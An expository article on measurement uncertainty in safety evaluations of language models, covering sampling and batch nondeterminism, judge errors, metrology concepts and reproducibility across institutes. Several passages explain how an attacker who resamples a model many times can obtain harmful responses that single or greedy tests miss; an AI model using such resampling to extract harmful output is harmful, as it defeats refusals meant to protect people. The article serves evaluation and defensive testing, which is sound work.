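# Measurement uncertainty in safety evaluations of language models whose answers vary

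## How a safety evaluation works and why its result varies

A safety evaluation tests how a language model responds to requests it should refuse. An evaluator sends the model a set of harmful prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or with making a weapon, and counts how many responses break a stated safety rule. The share that do is the violation rate. Some developers instead report the share of harmless responses. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a harmless rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%) for Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests about child safety, or a violation rate of 0.10%. This was a single-turn test, as Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) uses the term, meaning that the evaluator assesses one response to one user query.

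Such a result needs a ± figure partly because a language model does not always answer the same prompt in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four openly available models, 20 times each, under different settings. When one prompt asked for a copyrighted passage, the model refused 10 times, gave a partial answer 7 times and complied 3 times. An evaluator who had sent that prompt only once would have recorded just one of these outcomes. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew more than one kind of outcome. Part of this variation comes from the changes in settings, and all four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the percentages may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

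### From a prompt to a violation rate

Suppose an evaluator prompts a model to write a text message that would trick a pensioner into revealing a bank password. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model takes in these tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next in the text.

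A second step turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has the logit zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that the evaluator or the provider chooses. Imagine that only two tokens are in play: "I", the beginning of "I can't help with that", with a logit of 3, and "Sure", with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1 the probability of "Sure" is 12%. Halving the temperature cuts it to 2%, and doubling the temperature raises it to 27%. At temperature zero the formula breaks down, and the software simply takes the token with the highest logit. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

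At any temperature above zero, a sampler draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. The randomness comes from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same draw, so an evaluator can vary the seed to see what else the model might have written. Larsen's 20 settings were five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.

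The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces an end marker or the response reaches a length limit. A response of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 draws, and the early ones can greatly affect the rest. For example, if the response begins with "Sure", the model computes every later logit from text that already includes the start of a compliant answer.

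A judge labels the finished response. The judge can be a person or a simple program, but it is often a second language model with written grading instructions. To compare the four models, Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku sort each response into refusal, partial answer or compliance. The evaluator then decides which labels count as violations. For the copyrighted passage, the violation rate is 15% if only full compliance counts and 50% if partial answers count as well. The violation rate for the whole test is the share of all responses, across all prompts, that count as violations.

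### The machinery behind a response

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but its output can still vary because of how computers run large models. The arithmetic takes place on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that carry out many operations at the same time. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. An inference engine is the software that receives requests, calls the kernels in the right order and returns the tokens. Larsen used vLLM, a common inference engine. To keep the hardware busy, the engine processes several requests together as a batch. When an evaluator uses a model over the internet, the batch usually includes other users' requests.

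The size of the batch can alter the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation at temperature zero to changes in batch size. Kernels may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding then gives slightly different sums. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return the same responses. But a user can't control what other people send, so the output varies for no reason the user can see.

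Responses can also differ significantly with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, so a small early difference has more room to grow.

### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

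Variance and standard deviation describe how far results scatter. Suppose an evaluator runs the same test five times and finds violation rates of 3.4%, 4.2%, 3.8%, 4.6% and 4.0%. The mean is 4.0%. To find the variance, the evaluator squares each result's distance from the mean, adds up the squares and divides by one less than the number of results: (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0) / 4 = 0.20. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 0.45 percentage points. It indicates how far a single run typically falls from the mean.

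The mean of five runs varies less than the result of a single run. Its uncertainty is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here it is 0.45 / √5, or 0.20 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

A 95% confidence interval extends some multiple of the standard error to either side of the mean. With many runs, the multiple is 1.96. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the usual correction for this raises the multiple to 2.78. The interval is then 4.0% ± 0.56 percentage points, or roughly 3.4% to 4.6%. If the evaluator repeated the whole set of five runs many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the long-run average.

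An unexplained ± sign is ambiguous because it can mean one standard error or the two or three standard errors of a confidence interval. It can also mislead near the ends of the scale. For example, a harmless rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% would extend to 100.05%, which is impossible.

### Random and systematic error

The interval from 3.4% to 4.6% covers only what changed between the five runs. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, from systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably.

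Suppose the judge in the five runs misses one violation in five and never flags a harmless response. If the true violation rate is 5%, the measured rate will be about 4%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. More runs narrow the interval around the wrong number, and the interval above already excludes the true value of 5%. To correct the error, the evaluator can have people relabel a sample of the responses, estimate how many violations the judge misses, and adjust the measured rate. The correction is also uncertain because it is based on a sample.

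Whether an effect counts as random or systematic can depend on the design of the test. If an evaluator uses one type of GPU throughout, any effect of that type on the responses is a constant shift, which rerunning the test will not reveal. If the evaluator spreads the same test over ten types, the effect shows up as scatter in the results.

### What metrology adds

Metrology, the science of measurement, has long dealt with results that contain both kinds of error. Its general rules appear in the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Under these rules, a measurement result normally consists of an estimate and a statement of its uncertainty, meaning the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. The rules extend to measurements that are essentially computational, so they could cover a count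 of labelled responses. However, the guide's definition of measurement also requires comparison with a measurement standard, and safety evaluation has nothing like a reference weight. The nearest counterpart is probably a set of responses whose labels experts have agreed on.

The statement of uncertainty is based on an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of uncertainty, its size, how the evaluator estimated it and what it contributes to the total. A budget can include sources that the reruns did not measure, such as the judge's errors. This is also why the JCGM vocabulary has a separate term, "coverage interval", for a range based on all the available information, and advises against calling it a confidence interval. JCGM warns that leaving out an important source can lead to wrong decisions about whether an item meets its specification.

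Evaluators of AI systems have been late to adopt these methods. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. They expected better metrology to reduce the need for large safety margins. Later official guidance, *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026 by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States and the European Union, recommends that evaluators run several trials per test item, check automated judges against human labels and report standard errors or intervals. However, it mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes refusal testing.

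### The sources of variation

Two careful evaluators can differ at each step between the prompt and the violation rate. The last column of the table covers the simplest check, in which one evaluator reruns the same test with new seeds and the same equipment.

| Source | What can differ | Does a simple rerun reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Which harmful requests the test includes, out of all those it might have included | No, the prompts stay the same |
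| Sampled responses | The random draw of each token at temperatures above zero | Yes |
| Batching | The number of other requests that the engine processes at the same time | Yes, if the load on the server changes |
| Hardware and software | GPU type and number, numerical precision, inference engine and its settings | No, unless the provider changes something between runs |
| Judge and wording | The judge's mistakes, its grading instructions and the phrasing of each prompt | Only the part that comes from the judge's own randomness |

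Evaluators who rent access to a model may not know everything in the hardware and software row. Two providers can serve a model under the same name but run it differently. For example, one may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The provider's name alone does not show which version produced the responses.

### A worked example

The example used throughout is a hypothetical evaluation with invented numbers. An evaluator collects 10 responses to each of 500 harmful prompts, 5,000 in all. An automated judge flags 185 of them as violations, a rate of 3.7%.

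The same 3.7% can arise in very different ways. At one extreme, 185 different prompts each drew a single flagged response, and the model has a small chance of failing on a wide range of requests. At the other, the judge flagged all 10 responses to 18 prompts and 5 responses to one more. The result then depends on 19 prompts, and another selection of 500 might have contained 10 or 30 such prompts. The judge can also make mistakes, and because it passed so many responses, overlooked violations in even a small share of them would raise the rate noticeably. If all 185 flags were correct but 1% of the other 4,815 responses were violations that the judge overlooked, the count would rise by 48 and the violation rate would be 4.7%.

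## What quantity a safety evaluation measures

An evaluator has to decide which quantity is being measured before estimating how far the 3.7% in the worked example lies from the true value. Metrologists call this quantity the measurand, which JCGM's vocabulary of metrology defines as the "quantity intended to be measured" (*2.3 measurand*). A measurement may capture a slightly different quantity. In one of JCGM's examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, so a measurement taken at 23 °C, when the length is different, has to be corrected. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary on the vocabulary, concludes that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

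The definition of the measured quantity needs only as much detail as the purpose requires. JCGM's guide to uncertainty, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), illustrates this with a steel bar about one metre long. The definition has to state a temperature and an air pressure if the bar is to be measured to the nearest micrometre, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. Similarly, an evaluator can probably leave the type of GPU out of the definition when trying to tell a violation rate of 1% from one of 20%, but may have to include it when trying to tell 3.5% from 3.7%.

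If the definition leaves out a condition that affects the result, the measurand has more than one value. Suppose the definition in the worked example doesn't mention temperature, and the model's long-run violation rate is 3.4% at a temperature of 0.7 and 4.0% at a temperature of 1. Both rates fit the definition, and collecting more responses will not show which one to report. JCGM calls this definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that results from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can achieve in practice, and the evaluator can reduce it only by making the definition more specific.

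### What the definition has to fix

The phrase "the model's violation rate" leaves at least five things open:

- The prompts. The rate can refer to the 500 prompts in the test or to a wider population of harmful requests. The mix of topics also matters. In Larsen's test, 112 of the 876 prompts concerned copyrighted material, and these drew full compliance 45.9% of the time.
- The temperature and other sampling settings. Across Larsen's four models, an average of 7.8% of prompts drew more than one kind of outcome at temperature zero, against 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Yet full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, possibly because some of the responses were too incoherent to be of any help.
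- The serving stack, meaning the hardware, numerical format, inference software and settings that turn a model's weights into responses.
- The safety rule and who applies it. When Larsen gave two judges the same instructions and the same 35,005 responses, one found full compliance in 5.6% of them and the other in 8.3%.
- The treatment of repeated responses. An evaluator with 10 responses to a prompt can take the average, count the prompt as a failure if any response is a violation, or go by the majority.

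Two evaluators who settle these points differently will publish numbers that look comparable but are not. This problem is common in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, come from comparing rates that measure different things.

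A fuller definition for the worked example might be the average probability, across these 500 prompts, that a response breaks the written safety rule as a panel of experts would apply it. The definition would also specify the model version, the serving stack and a temperature of 1. Under this definition, the automated judge is a measuring instrument, and its mistakes are errors that the evaluator should correct. The evaluator could instead define the measurand as the share of responses that this judge flags. The judge's mistakes would then not count as errors, but the result would be less useful to anyone who wants to know how often the model gives harmful help.

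### These prompts or all similar prompts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy for tests with right and wrong answers. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The same distinction applies to a violation rate, because it is also an average of yes-or-no labels.

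The benchmark rate and the generalized rate can have the same estimate but very different uncertainties. In the version of the worked example where the flags come from 19 prompts, only one prompt gave mixed results, with 5 flags out of 10. Rerunning the same 500 prompts would therefore hardly change the result, and the standard error of the benchmark rate is about 0.03 percentage points. The uncertainty of the generalized rate must also account for the choice of prompts. The violation rates of the individual prompts have a standard deviation of 18.8 percentage points. Dividing by √500 gives a standard error of 0.84 percentage points, about 25 times as large.

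Evaluators often use this second calculation without deciding which quantity they want to measure. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of the work, this calculation gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The choice of quantity can also affect comparisons, since two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator and recommends stating it.

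For safety, the generalized rate is usually closer to what people want to know. However, estimating it means assuming that the test prompts resemble a random sample from some population, and nobody has a complete list of harmful requests to draw from. Larsen's prompts, for example, came from two published collections of direct requests. Even a very precise result from such a set may not apply to requests with a disguised purpose.

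### The average rate and the chance of at least one violation

A user who receives a refusal can simply ask again. If each response to a prompt has a probability p of being a violation, each has a probability 1 − p of being safe. The probability that k independent responses are all safe is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one violation in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The any-of-k rate for a whole test is the average of this quantity over the prompts. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) use it in *Stochastic CHAOS* to describe an attacker who can generate many responses and pick out a harmful one.

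The any-of-k rate can differ greatly between models with the same average. If model A always fails on 3% of the prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 3% of the time on every prompt, both average 3%, but only model B's any-of-k rate rises as k increases.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate | 3% | 3% |
| Prompts with at least one violation in 10 attempts | 3% | 26% |
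| Prompts with at least one violation in 100 attempts | 3% | 95% |
| Prompts on which most of 10 responses are violations | 3% | Almost 0% |

Models A and B are the two extremes. If a model's average rate is 3%, its any-of-100 rate must be between 3% and 95% in the long run. An evaluator needs the results for individual prompts to narrow this range. In the worked example, the share of prompts with at least one flagged response is 3.8% if all the flags came from 19 prompts, and 37% if 185 different prompts had one flag each.

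Which quantity is more useful depends on the threat. The average rate suits a service where many people each ask once, because it gives the expected share of harmful responses. The any-of-k rate is more useful against a determined attacker, who needs only one harmful response. The majority outcome is a poor guide to either risk, since it would make model B look almost perfectly safe.

The any-of-k rate is harder to measure when k is large. If a prompt has a violation probability of 1%, 10 responses have a 90% chance of including no violations, but 100 responses have a 63% chance of including at least one. An evaluator with 10 responses per prompt therefore can't calculate an any-of-100 rate without assuming something about the prompts that produced no violations.

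This limitation affects Larsen's estimate of how quickly repeated requests succeed. Larsen studied 454 combinations of prompt and model that had produced full compliance at least once in 20 responses. An attacker would need a median of two attempts to obtain a compliant response, and five would be enough for 69% of the combinations. These figures exclude combinations that produced no full compliance in 20 responses, including some that would probably produce it within 50 or 100.

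### Variation as noise or as part of the quantity

Metrologists usually treat the scatter between repeated readings as an imperfection. JCGM's guide assumes that the readings differ because influence quantities are not completely constant. An influence quantity is something other than the quantity being measured that changes the result, such as room temperature. The guide's assumption suits greedy decoding, where only the arithmetic varies between runs.

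It is less suitable for a model running at a temperature of 1, because the random draw is then part of how the model produces its responses. Fixing the seed would hide the other responses the model might have given. Under JCGM's guide, if a phenomenon can be represented only as a distribution of values, the measurands are the quantities that describe that distribution. When a response either is or is not a violation, one number describes the distribution for a prompt, the probability p of a violation. The test as a whole has 500 such probabilities, and the average rate and the any-of-k rate both summarise them.

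The spread from sampling is therefore part of the measurand. It still creates uncertainty, because 10 responses give only a rough estimate of the violation probability p. Collecting more responses reduces the uncertainty about p but doesn't change p. If p is 30% for a prompt, the model will continue to produce both refusals and violations, however precisely the evaluator knows p.

Batch size and hardware are not part of the model, and whether they count as influence quantities depends partly on the definition. JCGM's *2.52 influence quantity* restricts the term to things that affect the reading without affecting the quantity being measured. When someone measures a rod with a micrometer, this includes the micrometer's temperature but not the rod's. A judge resembles the micrometer, since it labels the responses but doesn't change them. Batch size is more like the rod's temperature, because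 it can change the response itself. JCGM's guide to uncertainty uses the term more broadly, to cover both kinds of effect. The broader meaning is more practical for safety evaluations because both can move the measured rate away from the measurand.

An evaluator can also make the serving stack part of the measurand. If a regulator wants to know how a set of model weights behaves wherever people run it, the GPU type and batch size are influence quantities, and the evaluator has to include their effects in the uncertainty. For a bank that plans to buy access from one provider, the definition can include that provider's hardware, software and usual range of batch sizes, because the bank's customers will receive responses under those conditions. The result will have fewer sources of uncertainty, but it may not hold for another provider.

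### Three kinds of stability

People who want a model to be "reproducible" may have different properties in mind. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three:

- Bitwise determinism means that the whole output is identical, down to the last bit, every time the model runs. It requires decoding without random sampling, kernels that always add numbers in the same order, and the same hardware and software versions.
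- Distributional reproducibility means that individual responses may differ but the frequencies of the different outcomes remain the same across seeds, hardware and batches.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or practical outcome stays the same when the wording of the response varies. For example, a model might refuse every time in different words.

A model's answers can vary in wording from run to run and still be fairly stable in meaning. When Larsen ran Qwen 2.5 7B five times at temperature zero, the model gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of the prompts. The label assigned by the judge changed for 9.2% of the prompts, and the judge's own inconsistency caused at least a ninth of those changes. Stability in meaning doesn't show that a model is safe, since a model that helped with every harmful request would also be perfectly stable.

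Distributional reproducibility is the most relevant property for measuring a violation rate. Two laboratories that use different seeds will collect different responses, but their rates should agree within sampling uncertainty. If the rates differ by more than that, something else in the procedure or the serving stack is affecting the result.

### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines regards the variation at temperature zero as a defect that engineers should fix, and in September 2025 it called accepting the variation "defeatism". Its solution is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same numerical result regardless of which other requests the GPU processes with it. It demonstrated the kernels with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The kernels made inference slower, and in one comparison the standard software took 26 seconds while the improved deterministic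 version took 42.

Deterministic inference is useful enough to justify this drawback for some purposes. If an evaluator compares two versions of a model on a deterministic system, any change in a response must come from the new version. Determinism also helps developers during on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from responses it has just generated itself. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which concerns another inference engine, warns that inconsistent inference can make the model learn, in effect, from the responses of a slightly different model.

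Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is useful for debugging, for regression tests (checks that an update has not broken anything) and for exact on-policy training. They object to making it the normal way to deploy and evaluate models, because a single deterministic run can miss rare violations. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response when the model samples, but the greedy response is a refusal. A greedy test records a risk of zero, but an attacker who draws 16 samples has a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

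This arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how often such prompts occur. Joshi and colleagues also present a table showing a large gap between greedy and sampled risk for several well-known models. They describe its values as simulated, so the table illustrates the argument but is not evidence about those models.

Better evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget specific information, such as private data. Tests of unlearning mostly use greedy decoding. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) tested the leading methods with sampled responses and found that all of them leaked information. An example in *Leak@k* (2025) suggests how this can happen. Once the sampler had picked the first token of a sensitive passage, the tokens that followed became much more likely. Greedy decoding would miss such a passage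 if another first token was slightly more likely.

The same effect can occur with refusals. In the earlier example with two possible first tokens, "Sure" had a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1. If every response that begins with "Sure" complies and every other response refuses, the violation rate for that prompt is 12% with sampling and 0% with greedy decoding. If the two probabilities were swapped, the rates would be 88% and 100%. A greedy test therefore measures the share of prompts for which choosing the most probable token at each step produces a violation. This share can be higher or lower than the average violation rate with sampling. In Larsen's test, full compliance was more common at temperature zero than at a temperature of 1, so greedy decoding does not always make a model look safer. Greedy decoding is the right setting for testing a product that uses it, but a poor substitute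 for sampling when the product samples.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an evaluator can choose the kernels and the decoding method separately. Joshi and colleagues largely equate deterministic inference with greedy decoding, but an evaluator can also sample deterministically. Batch-invariant kernels keep token probabilities the same across runs, and the evaluator can sample from them with as many seeds as the test needs. If the evaluator records 100 seeds for each prompt, someone else with the same hardware and software can reproduce all 100 responses, including any rare violations.

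## Repeatability and reproducibility

When an evaluator reruns a safety test, the two results usually agree more closely with each other than with a result from another institute that uses its own hardware, software and judge. Metrologists therefore report the measurement conditions along with the scatter. They call agreement between repeated results precision, and JCGM divides it into repeatability, intermediate precision and reproducibility according to what changes between measurements. Precise results can still be wrong, because two institutes that use the same judge share its systematic errors.

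### Three sets of conditions

JCGM defines repeatability as the precision of measurements made over a short period with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Intermediate precision covers a longer period with the same procedure and location, but other conditions can change. These may include calibrations, operators and measuring systems, according to AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*. Reproducibility is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems all differ.

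The table shows how the three terms apply to the test with 500 prompts. An endpoint is the network address where a provider's service accepts requests.

| Term | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | One team reruns the test on the same endpoint within an hour | The random draws |
| Intermediate precision | The same team reruns the test every week for two months | Also the staff, the load on the server and any updates to the software or the judge |
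| Reproducibility | Another institute runs the test with its own serving stack and judge | Also the GPUs, the inference engine, the test code and the way people read the instructions |

A team that rents access to a model can't keep the load on the server constant, so its reruns within an hour only approximate repeatability conditions. The larger risk over two months is that the provider replaces the model. Any change in the violation rate would then be a change in the thing being measured, not a lack of precision.

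Laboratories in many fields follow ISO 5725, a series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), defines reproducibility more strictly than JCGM does, because it requires laboratories to use the same method on identical test items, whereas JCGM allows different procedures. Suppose one institute counts partial answers as violations and another does not. The gap between their rates is a matter of reproducibility in JCGM's sense but not in ISO's, because the institutes used different methods. JCGM advises stating which conditions changed and which did not, which is more informative than the word "reproducibility" alone.

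Identical test items are easier to supply in AI than in chemistry, at least for open models. A chemist has to mix a batch of ore thoroughly before dividing it among laboratories, but every institute can download the same weights and prompts.

Repeated tests also have to be independent. ISO (2019) asks operators to carry out the repeats as if each were a test of a different material. An evaluator who reruns a test on deterministic software with the same seeds breaks this rule, because the second set of responses is a copy of the first. A human grader who labels 10 responses to the same prompt in a row may also break it by remembering the earlier labels. If this is a concern, ISO suggests considering coded samples, so that the operator can't tell which ones are repeats.

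ISO uses "laboratory" to mean a combination of operator, equipment and test site, and one building can contain several if they have separate staff and equipment. This definition suits AI evaluation well, since tests run in London and Singapore differ mainly because of the people and the software. Two teams in one institute could count as two laboratories if each wrote its own test code and ran its own serving stack.

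Intermediate precision is often the most realistic measure for a single team. In chemical analysis, the standard deviation under intermediate conditions may be two or three times the repeatability standard deviation, according to ISO (2023). In a study of copper ore by 35 laboratories, the ratio was 1.5 when only the time of measurement changed. These ratios may not apply to language models, but a team can find its own by comparing the scatter of weekly runs with the scatter of runs on the same day.

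Machine-learning writers often use "reproducible" to mean bitwise deterministic. To a metrologist, identical output from one machine is perfect repeatability, but it is not evidence of reproducibility. A team with fixed seeds and batch-invariant kernels might measure 3.7% in every run, while an institute using a different inference engine consistently measures 4.5%.

### The ISO 5725 model

ISO 5725 describes each test result as a sum of three terms:

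y = m + B + e

Here m is the general mean over all laboratories. B is the laboratory effect, the amount by which one laboratory's average differs from m. The residual e is the random error in each result under repeatability conditions. If B and e are independent, their variances add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The reproducibility variance s_R² is the sum of the between-laboratory variance s_L² and the repeatability variance s_r². This statistical model is for results on a continuous scale, but ISO allows a result to be calculated from a set of observations. A violation rate based on 5,000 responses changes in steps of 0.02 percentage points, which is probably close enough to continuous.

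Suppose four institutes each run the test from the worked example three times, with these invented results:

| Institute | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| B | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| C | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| D | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The general mean is 3.7%. Within each institute the three runs have a variance of 0.04, so the repeatability standard deviation is √0.04, or 0.20 percentage points. The four means have a variance of 0.347. A small part of this, 0.04 / 3 or 0.013, is scatter between runs that averaging has not removed. Subtracting it leaves a between-laboratory variance of 0.333. The reproducibility variance is therefore 0.333 + 0.04 = 0.373, and the reproducibility standard deviation is 0.61 percentage points, three times the repeatability figure. (If the laboratories differ very little, the subtraction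 can give a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero.)

The two standard deviations lead to different conclusions when results disagree. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, so 95% of differences should be smaller than about 2.8 (1.96 × √2) times the single-result standard deviation. ISO calls this value the repeatability limit for two runs in one laboratory and the reproducibility limit for two laboratories. In the example, the limits are about 0.55 and 1.7 percentage points. If a developer reports 3.7% and an outside auditor finds 4.9%, the gap of 1.2 points is unremarkable because it is within the reproducibility limit, but the same gap would be suspicious between two runs by one team.

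Extra runs by a single team reduce only the repeatability part of the uncertainty. In the example, one run has a standard uncertainty of 0.61 percentage points as an estimate of the general mean. Four runs at one institute reduce it to 0.59, while one run at each of four institutes reduces it to 0.31. Even a thousand runs at one institute would not reduce it below 0.58, the between-laboratory standard deviation. An evaluator with money for four runs can estimate the general mean much more precisely by having a different institute do each run, if other institutes are willing to take part.

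Manufacturers use the same words differently in gauge R&R ("repeatability and reproducibility") studies, which check whether a measuring instrument and its operators are precise enough for a production line. *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision Under ISO 5725* (Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki, 2026) points out that reproducibility variance in these studies corresponds to only the between-laboratory variance in ISO 5725. In the example, the two conventions give similar standard deviations, 0.58 and 0.61 percentage points. If the institutes hardly differed but each one's runs varied widely, the reproducibility figure would be small in a gauge R&R study and large in an ISO 5725 study.

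With so few institutes, the estimate of the between-laboratory variance is very uncertain. In the example, the estimate is 0.333, and its standard error is 0.22 by Takeshita and colleagues' formula. According to the 1994 standard, the limits may not have a probability close to 95% when fewer than 30 laboratories take part, but they are still useful for judging whether a difference could be due to chance.

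### Agreement on yes-or-no outcomes

A single label is a category, so it can't be described by a mean and a residual the way a numerical measurement can. Food microbiologists faced this problem with tests that show only whether a bacterium is present. Langton, Chevennement and colleagues (2002), in *Analysing collaborative trials for qualitative microbiological methods*, considered the usual measures inapplicable to such tests and introduced two others. Accordance is the chance that two results from the same laboratory agree, and concordance is the chance that two results from different laboratories agree.

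If a prompt has a probability p of producing a violation, two independent responses are both violations with probability p² and both safe with probability (1 − p)². The accordance for that prompt is

p² + (1 − p)²

The probability that two independent answers to the same prompt agree, meaning both refuse or both comply, is 100% if the model always refuses or always complies. It is 58% if the model refuses 30% of the time, and it falls to a minimum of 50% if the model refuses half the time.

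An evaluator doesn't know p but can count the pairs of responses that agree. Ten responses form 45 pairs. If the judge flags three of the ten, both responses are flagged in 3 pairs and neither is flagged in 21, so 24 of the 45 pairs (53%) agree. Putting 3/10 into the formula gives 58%, which is too high because it also pairs each response with itself.

The accordance for the whole test is the average across prompts. In the worked example, it is 99.9% if all the flags came from 19 prompts and 92.6% if 185 prompts had one flag each, although the violation rate is 3.7% in both cases.

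The method also works for more than two outcomes. *Laboratory evaluation of the miniature direct-on-blood PCR nucleic acid lateral flow immunoassay*, a study of a malaria test, added up the squares of the proportions of four possible outcomes. Larsen's test of the copyrighted passage produced 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full compliances, so 69 of the 190 pairs agree, or 36%. Larsen varied the temperature as well as the seed, so this is not accordance in the strict sense. The malaria study also used its terms loosely, since the five operators it compared for concordance all worked in one laboratory with the same equipment. JCGM would probably class their agreement as intermediate precision.

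Agreement within laboratories can be high even when agreement between them is poor. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison for the detection of "Flavescence dorée" phytoplasma*, a study of tests for a grapevine disease, reports agreement above 80% within laboratories for every method. Agreement between laboratories was only 52.1% for one method and 57.9% for another, compared with the 50% expected from tossing two fair coins. Each laboratory could have rerun its own tests without discovering this disagreement.

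When violations are rare, however, concordance is a weak check on whether institutes agree. If two institutes have violation probabilities p₁ and p₂ for a prompt, their concordance is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), and the average of their accordances exceeds it by (p₁ − p₂)². Suppose one institute finds no violations and the other finds a 3.7% chance of a violation on every prompt. The average accordance is 96.4% and the concordance is 96.3%, so the institutes appear to agree almost perfectly, even though one found the model completely safe. Concordance is more informative when the disagreement is concentrated in a few prompts. If one institute always gets a refusal on a prompt and the other always gets compliance, accordance is 100% at both institutes and concordance is 0%. An evaluator should therefore compare the violation rates as well as the agreement on individual prompts.

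### The November 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, government institutes from the US, UK and Singapore tested the same language model and compared their results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes this pilot. The institutes wanted to learn about methods, so they chose an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, and public tests of ability instead of harmful prompts. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer. The bottom row of the table is the standard deviation of the three scores, calculated here from the published results.

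| Institute | GSM8K, first results (% correct) | GSM8K, after debugging (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to output parsing (how software extracts the final answer from a response) and to limits on response length. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, 0.2 points below the US score. The UK used different examples, which may account for some of the remaining differences in scores.

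In the ISO model, each institute's single score includes its own institute bias, B, and run-to-run error, e. The standard deviation of the three scores therefore estimates the reproducibility standard deviation directly, but separating the contributions of B and e would take at least two runs at each institute.

The ± figures don't fill this gap. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the choice of questions gives a score of 96.4% a standard error of √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), or 0.5 percentage points. This matches the stated error, and the UK's figure of 0.6 fits the same formula. These errors therefore appear to describe how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. Since the institutes all used GSM8K, the choice of questions can't explain why their scores differed. The ± 0.5 is also a poor guide to the likely gap between two institutes, which was much larger in the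 first results.

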